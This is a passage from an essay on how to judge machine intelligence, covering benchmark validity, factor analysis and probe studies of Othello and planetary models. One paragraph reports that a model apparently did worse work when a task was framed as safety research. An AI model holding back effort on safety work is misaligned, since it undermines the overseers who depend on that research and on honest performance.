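If a hundred computers each had the same three separate programs for chess, draughts and Go, and differed only in processor speed, the faster ones would search further ahead and so win more often at all three games. Scores on the three games would correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would find a general factor, in this case processor speed, even though each program could play only its own game.

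A hundred exact copies of one brilliant person would all get the same scores as one another, apart from luck. There would be no differences for a general factor to explain, even though every copy would be brilliant.

Factor analysis can find only what varies between the members of a group. Block asks whether a system has thought or reason at all, and the answer might be the same for every language model. A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that the models think, nor would a weak one show that they don't. Ilić and Gignac adopt a proposal by Gignac and a colleague to treat artificial general intelligence as the pattern of positive correlations across AI systems, rather than as a level of ability. The same limit is a problem for this proposal, because the hundred game-playing computers would count as having artificial general intelligence.

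Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the tests measuring what they seem to measure, but not on any factor analysis, because they point to the breadth of what one system can do.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Even a carefully marked spelling test has little construct validity as a measure of kindness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

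Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that borrows questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would do with harder arithmetic. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model might solve a problem but lose the mark for formatting its answer incorrectly.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by looking at correlations. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with scores on a geography test. If they don't, Kearns argues, there is no good reason to say that the tests measure mathematical ability in particular. Current AI benchmarks correlate strongly within categories, as they should, but almost as strongly across them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and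 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

A test may also measure different things in different groups. Repeating a long list of digits tests a person's short-term memory, but it tests very little if the person can write the digits down. A language model can refer back to the whole list in its input, so a perfect score means something different for the model than for a person working from memory.

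Psychologists often use Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern, to measure general reasoning in people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version, and the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. The models may have had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them, and ten is a small sample. Even so, the correlation is much lower than one would expect if the general factor in models were the same as the general factor in people.

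In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is a valid measure of a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If Thomson was right about how scores arise, no test could be a valid measure of general ability by this standard, because the general factor would summarise the causes of the scores without being one of them.

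### Intelligence as what the tests test

Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, complained that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler or a pair of scales. He wrote that nobody had isolated intelligence the way people had learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or in bricks.

A few months later, the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, proposed a way around the difficulty: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and meant it as a starting point, to keep until observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also separated intelligence from competence. Some army surgeons had low scores but were good at their work, and he suggested that they had taken longer to acquire their skill. He compared intelligence to an engine's power, and a special ability to the machine that uses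 the power.

By Boring's reasoning, a high score would not by itself make a language model intelligent, even if the tests define intelligence. He wrote that an animal's success in a maze would count as a test of intelligence only if someone had first shown that it correlated with the intelligence that human tests measure. Researchers would similarly have to show that a test measures the same thing in models as in people, and the result with Raven's matrices is a reason to doubt that it does.

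In 2014, van der Maas and two colleagues used mutualism to defend Boring's remark. They argued that if no single cause lies behind the scores, intelligence is a summary of many abilities, and which abilities to include is partly a matter of convention. Some disputes about machine intelligence are then less deep than they look, because two people could agree about everything a system can do and disagree only about which abilities belong in the summary.

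Crane goes further and denies that intelligence has any hidden nature for scientists to discover. In the interview with Arnold, he calls the use of "intelligence" for performance on IQ tests "a narrow stipulation". Someone who is poor at mathematics and logic may be very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. He denies that any single scale could rank people, animals and machines, with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He also rejects the idea of superintelligence, because he thinks it depends on such a scale.

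*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from a definition close to Legg and Hutter's. It argues that reducing general intelligence to a single number requires arbitrary choices. The success of Epoch AI's single dimension doesn't refute this. One number can rank language models fairly well because developers tend to improve them at many things at once. It would be much less useful for ranking a language model against a crow, which can't write an essay but can use a stick to get food out of a box.

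If there is no such scale, it makes little sense to ask where a machine ranks on it, but one can still ask whether the machine is intelligent or only competent. In Block's sense of "intelligent", the question is whether it thinks at all, and Crane believes that question has an answer, since he denies that language models have minds. In Crane's own sense, the question is like whether a translation is elegant or merely accurate. No instrument detects elegance, and critics may disagree about it, but they can point to the sentences that persuaded them, much as Ryle could point to his mountaineer's careful steps.

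## What internal workings and patterns of error add

Someone judging a machine can examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that there are hard limits to what we can learn about intelligence from behaviour. People and machines may do equally well on a task by very different means, and a score doesn't show which means a system used. He wants researchers to stop chasing high scores and find the mechanisms behind them.

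In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) compares AI research with psychology under behaviourism. In 1913 John Watson urged psychologists to study only what they could observe people and animals do, and for about half a century many of them treated beliefs and reasoning as outside science. Konigsberg thinks AI researchers inherited a similar restriction from Turing. He argues that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so seeing the output doesn't show which one produced it. Ryle's two boys could give the same answer to a multiplication problem, one by calculating it and the other by reciting it. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't identify the mechanism either, because they also record only outputs.

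This is true of a single output, but mechanisms that give the same answer to one question usually give different answers to others, so we could tell the boys apart by giving them an unfamiliar sum. More questions would fail to distinguish two mechanisms only if both gave the same answer to every possible question, as a person and Block's table might.

### Slow answers and odd mistakes

Konigsberg's own examples from psychology show how much behaviour can reveal about the process behind it. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they were the same block figure at different angles or mirror images. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees that one figure had to turn to line up with the other. Apparently they were turning the figure in their minds at a steady speed, since the angle should have made no difference if they had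 been comparing lists of features.

Children's mistakes are just as informative. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature, a "wug", and then a picture of two. The children called them "wugs", a word they could not have heard before. Children also say "goed", which they cannot have copied from adults. This mistake is better evidence than the correct "went" that a child has a rule for the past tense.

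Konigsberg treats such results as evidence about process that a purely behavioural approach would miss. But the experimenters recorded only what people did and how long they took. His argument works well against someone who only counts right answers, but much less well against someone who also studies timing, mistakes and what happens when the task changes.

Konigsberg recommends that kind of study for AI too. He asks researchers to work out which failures each possible mechanism would produce, and to follow how a model's abilities develop during training. He cites a 2023 study by Freda Shi and colleagues, who added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In some conditions, the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg says that a person who understands arithmetic wouldn't be confused by this. But irrelevant numbers confuse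 plenty of schoolchildren, so we would want to know how far people's scores fall on the same problems.

### Failures that come from the test

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies Chomsky's distinction between what someone knows and how well they show it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But in puppet shows staged by psychologists, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

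A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar of the language, and his inability to speak couldn't explain that failure.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or design a suitable version of the task for each. He and Zhenglong Zhou had tried limiting people in 2019. Image-recognition programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture is just noise. They sometimes give a pattern of visual noise a label that seems bizarre, such as "armadillo". In their study, people who had to choose between the program's label and another one picked the program's far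 more often than chance.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar dispute about language models. In a standard test of whether someone can follow another person's beliefs, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate, which suggested that it had only learned the usual story. Another team then found that many such errors disappeared when the story explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. On that evidence, the models often failed because they missed what the character could see, rather than because they couldn't reason about beliefs. But the explanation also makes the test easier, since working out who can see what is part of following someone's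 beliefs.

Critics can also set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds this bias in criticisms of neural networks. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

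A system can also do badly at something it is able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work when a task was framed as safety research. Calling a task safety research doesn't make it harder, so the model apparently had a capacity, in Block's sense, that it was not disposed to use when the task was described that way.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

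Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern of mistakes that would be strange in a person. They explain that a short exam can tell us a lot about a student because people misunderstand things in a few orderly ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, the same exam tells us less about them.

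The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three kinds of task.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
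| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported error rate for classifying is double the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed yes or no would be wrong half the time, so its rate would be 1.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that its word didn't rhyme, so it had the information it needed, even though a language model receives text as pieces of words, without their sound.

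The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent wrong idea of a concept or no consistent idea. They asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had produced. A model with a wrong but stable idea of a haiku should classify its own attempts consistently. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, the average was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03.

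These results give good reason not to treat a definition from one of these models as proof that it can use the concept. But Ryle would not have accepted a definition as proof from a person either. In his example, a boy who can only recite the rules of chess can't play. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with a concept, but models that met this requirement were only modestly more reliable on further questions. They didn't test people on the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. A model that uses a concept correctly in 60 per cent of difficult cases is also doing more than reciting the definition.

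### Predicting people's choices

A machine's agreement with people can be as hard to interpret as its mistakes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examine Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition, partly because it predicts people's choices well. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match those choices, so one would expect a good match whatever its internal workings.

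They concentrate on a game in which a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually goes to one planet but goes to the other 30 per cent of the time. There the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure. The aliens' chances of having treasure drift over time, so a good player has to keep learning and also remember where each rocket tends to go. The usual score for a model's predictions is

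$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of choices and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made at point $t$. Lower scores are better.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models information about the game but no training on human choices. They estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, so the comparison with the published scores is approximate.

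| Predictor | Score | Equivalent probability for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| The five other language models | 0.54 to 0.58 | 56 to 58% |
| A psychological model of learning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The five models came close to Centaur, but they had information about the current round's rewards that people didn't have when they chose. Without it, the two models the researchers retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. This weakens the claim that ordinary models can match Centaur, but it shows that predictions can look humanlike for reasons unrelated to how people choose.

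The comparison also assumes that the five models aren't cognitive. They include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Chen and colleagues think the best models of that period are intelligent. Someone who agrees will see two intelligent systems that make similar predictions after different training.

Da Pelo and colleagues support their assumption with a grid that scores how closely a system's workings follow a theory of the human mind. For the rocket game, a system must learn from each reward as it arrives, plan using the odds of reaching each planet, keep information in memory until the reward, and have a limited memory, as people do. Centaur meets only the requirement to keep information in memory, and scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure. Its marks for breadth and for matching human choices bring its total to 0.42.

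So the criticism of Centaur is that it remembers more than a person would. That makes sense if the aim is to model the human mind, as its makers proposed. But it is no reason to deny that a system thinks, just as the Martians' unfamiliar minds were no reason to deny that they thought.

### The board inside an Othello model

In a study published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a small language model for a process it might be using. They had trained it on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The lists contained only the names of squares, and nobody told the model the rules or that there was a board. It learned to suggest moves that were almost always legal. It might have done this by picking up patterns in the lists or by keeping track of the board.

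The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the model's internal activity. It identified the contents of about 98 per cent of squares correctly. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity to represent a disc of the other colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model used something like a board to choose its moves.

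Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. Researchers can therefore miss something inside a model by looking for it in the wrong form.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested other Othello models without looking inside. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each model briefly on a few examples. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that relied on the board should give those lists the same label. Scores ranged from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of network with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning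 to make legal moves had not helped the transformer use the board for a new task.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. It had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict those moves. This is compatible with Li's result, because a model can use information about the board to choose moves without relying on that information for a different task.

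Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a similar method on one of its language models in 2025. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. That answer alone could not show whether the model had remembered a single fact or made a short inference. The researchers found activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

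Explaining a whole model is much harder than tracing one answer. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Investigators who find no sign of reasoning inside a model may therefore have missed reasoning that is there.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would go, because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

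$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses are no help.

To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it briefly to predict forces. It did badly, even on our solar system. They then used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. For a comparison program that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the software found Newton's law every time.

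Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same model and found part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so the model had to learn from scratch that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it couldn't work out the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

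Liu and colleagues then trained new models that received positions as ordinary numbers. They added small errors to the past positions during training so that the models would learn to cope with their own mistakes. They varied how many past positions a model could see and used probes to look for forces and for the measurements of an ellipse. A probe scores 1 if it recovers a quantity perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

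| | Model that sees 2 positions | Model that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Measurements of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Predictions far ahead | less accurate | more accurate |

Two positions are enough to show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and under Newton's laws its earlier positions don't matter. A model that sees only two positions can use forces to predict the next one, while a model that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues think only the model that uses forces has grasped the mechanism, and they speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But the model that uses ellipses predicted more accurately, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first. The researchers could find forces and ellipses with their probes only because they already knew what to look for.

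Lacking Newton's law doesn't show that a system can't think, since Kepler lacked it too. The changing formulas are more worrying than the missing law. Kepler applied the same laws to every planet, whereas the original model behaved as if gravity worked differently in each sample.

### Which processes count

Internal evidence can't settle whether a system is intelligent without a theory of which processes count as intelligent. Even if researchers had a complete account of how a language model worked, they would still have to decide whether going from Dallas to Texas to Austin was reasoning, and whether fitting an ellipse was. Konigsberg admits that nobody knows whether the computations in a neural network deserve names like "reasoning", and Block's "richness" is too vague to decide the matter.

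A theory of intelligence developed in the obvious way, by studying how people and clever animals think, starts from behaviour, because we picked them out as thinkers by what they do. If behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence, such a theory seems to be no better.

Measurements of temperature once had the same problem. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. But thermometers later showed that touch could be wrong. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for that water, and the reading also helps predict whether the water will melt butter. So a method that was first checked against fallible judgements can later correct some of them.

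In the case of the planets, evidence from the model's behaviour and evidence from its internal workings have each corrected conclusions drawn from the other. The near-perfect predictions suggested that the model might have learned some physics, but the test with forces showed that it hadn't. Liu and colleagues looked inside the model and found that the way it received positions was part of the reason. After changing that, they found that a model could predict better while containing less of Newton's mechanics. None of this required a finished theory of intelligence. At each stage, someone had an idea of how the model worked that implied what they should find next, and the idea could have turned out to be wrong.

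We could come to trust a theory of which processes count in the same way. A theory that counts inference but not recall, for example, should help predict which systems will cope when a problem changes. The comparison with temperature is imperfect because physicists could compare thermometers filled with air, alcohol and mercury, whereas nearly all the agreed examples of intelligence are animals with brains. We could therefore mistake some peculiarity of brains for a requirement, as we might with the limited memory in Da Pelo and colleagues' grid. Crows and octopuses help a little, because their brains are organised very differently from ours. A process they share with us is more likely to matter than one found only in people.

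Someone who thinks the right behaviour is enough for intelligence could accept all of this, and value internal evidence because it helps predict what a system will do in untested conditions. They would still disagree with Block about two systems that worked differently but would behave alike in every condition. Nobody has yet built such a pair that could hold an hour's conversation.
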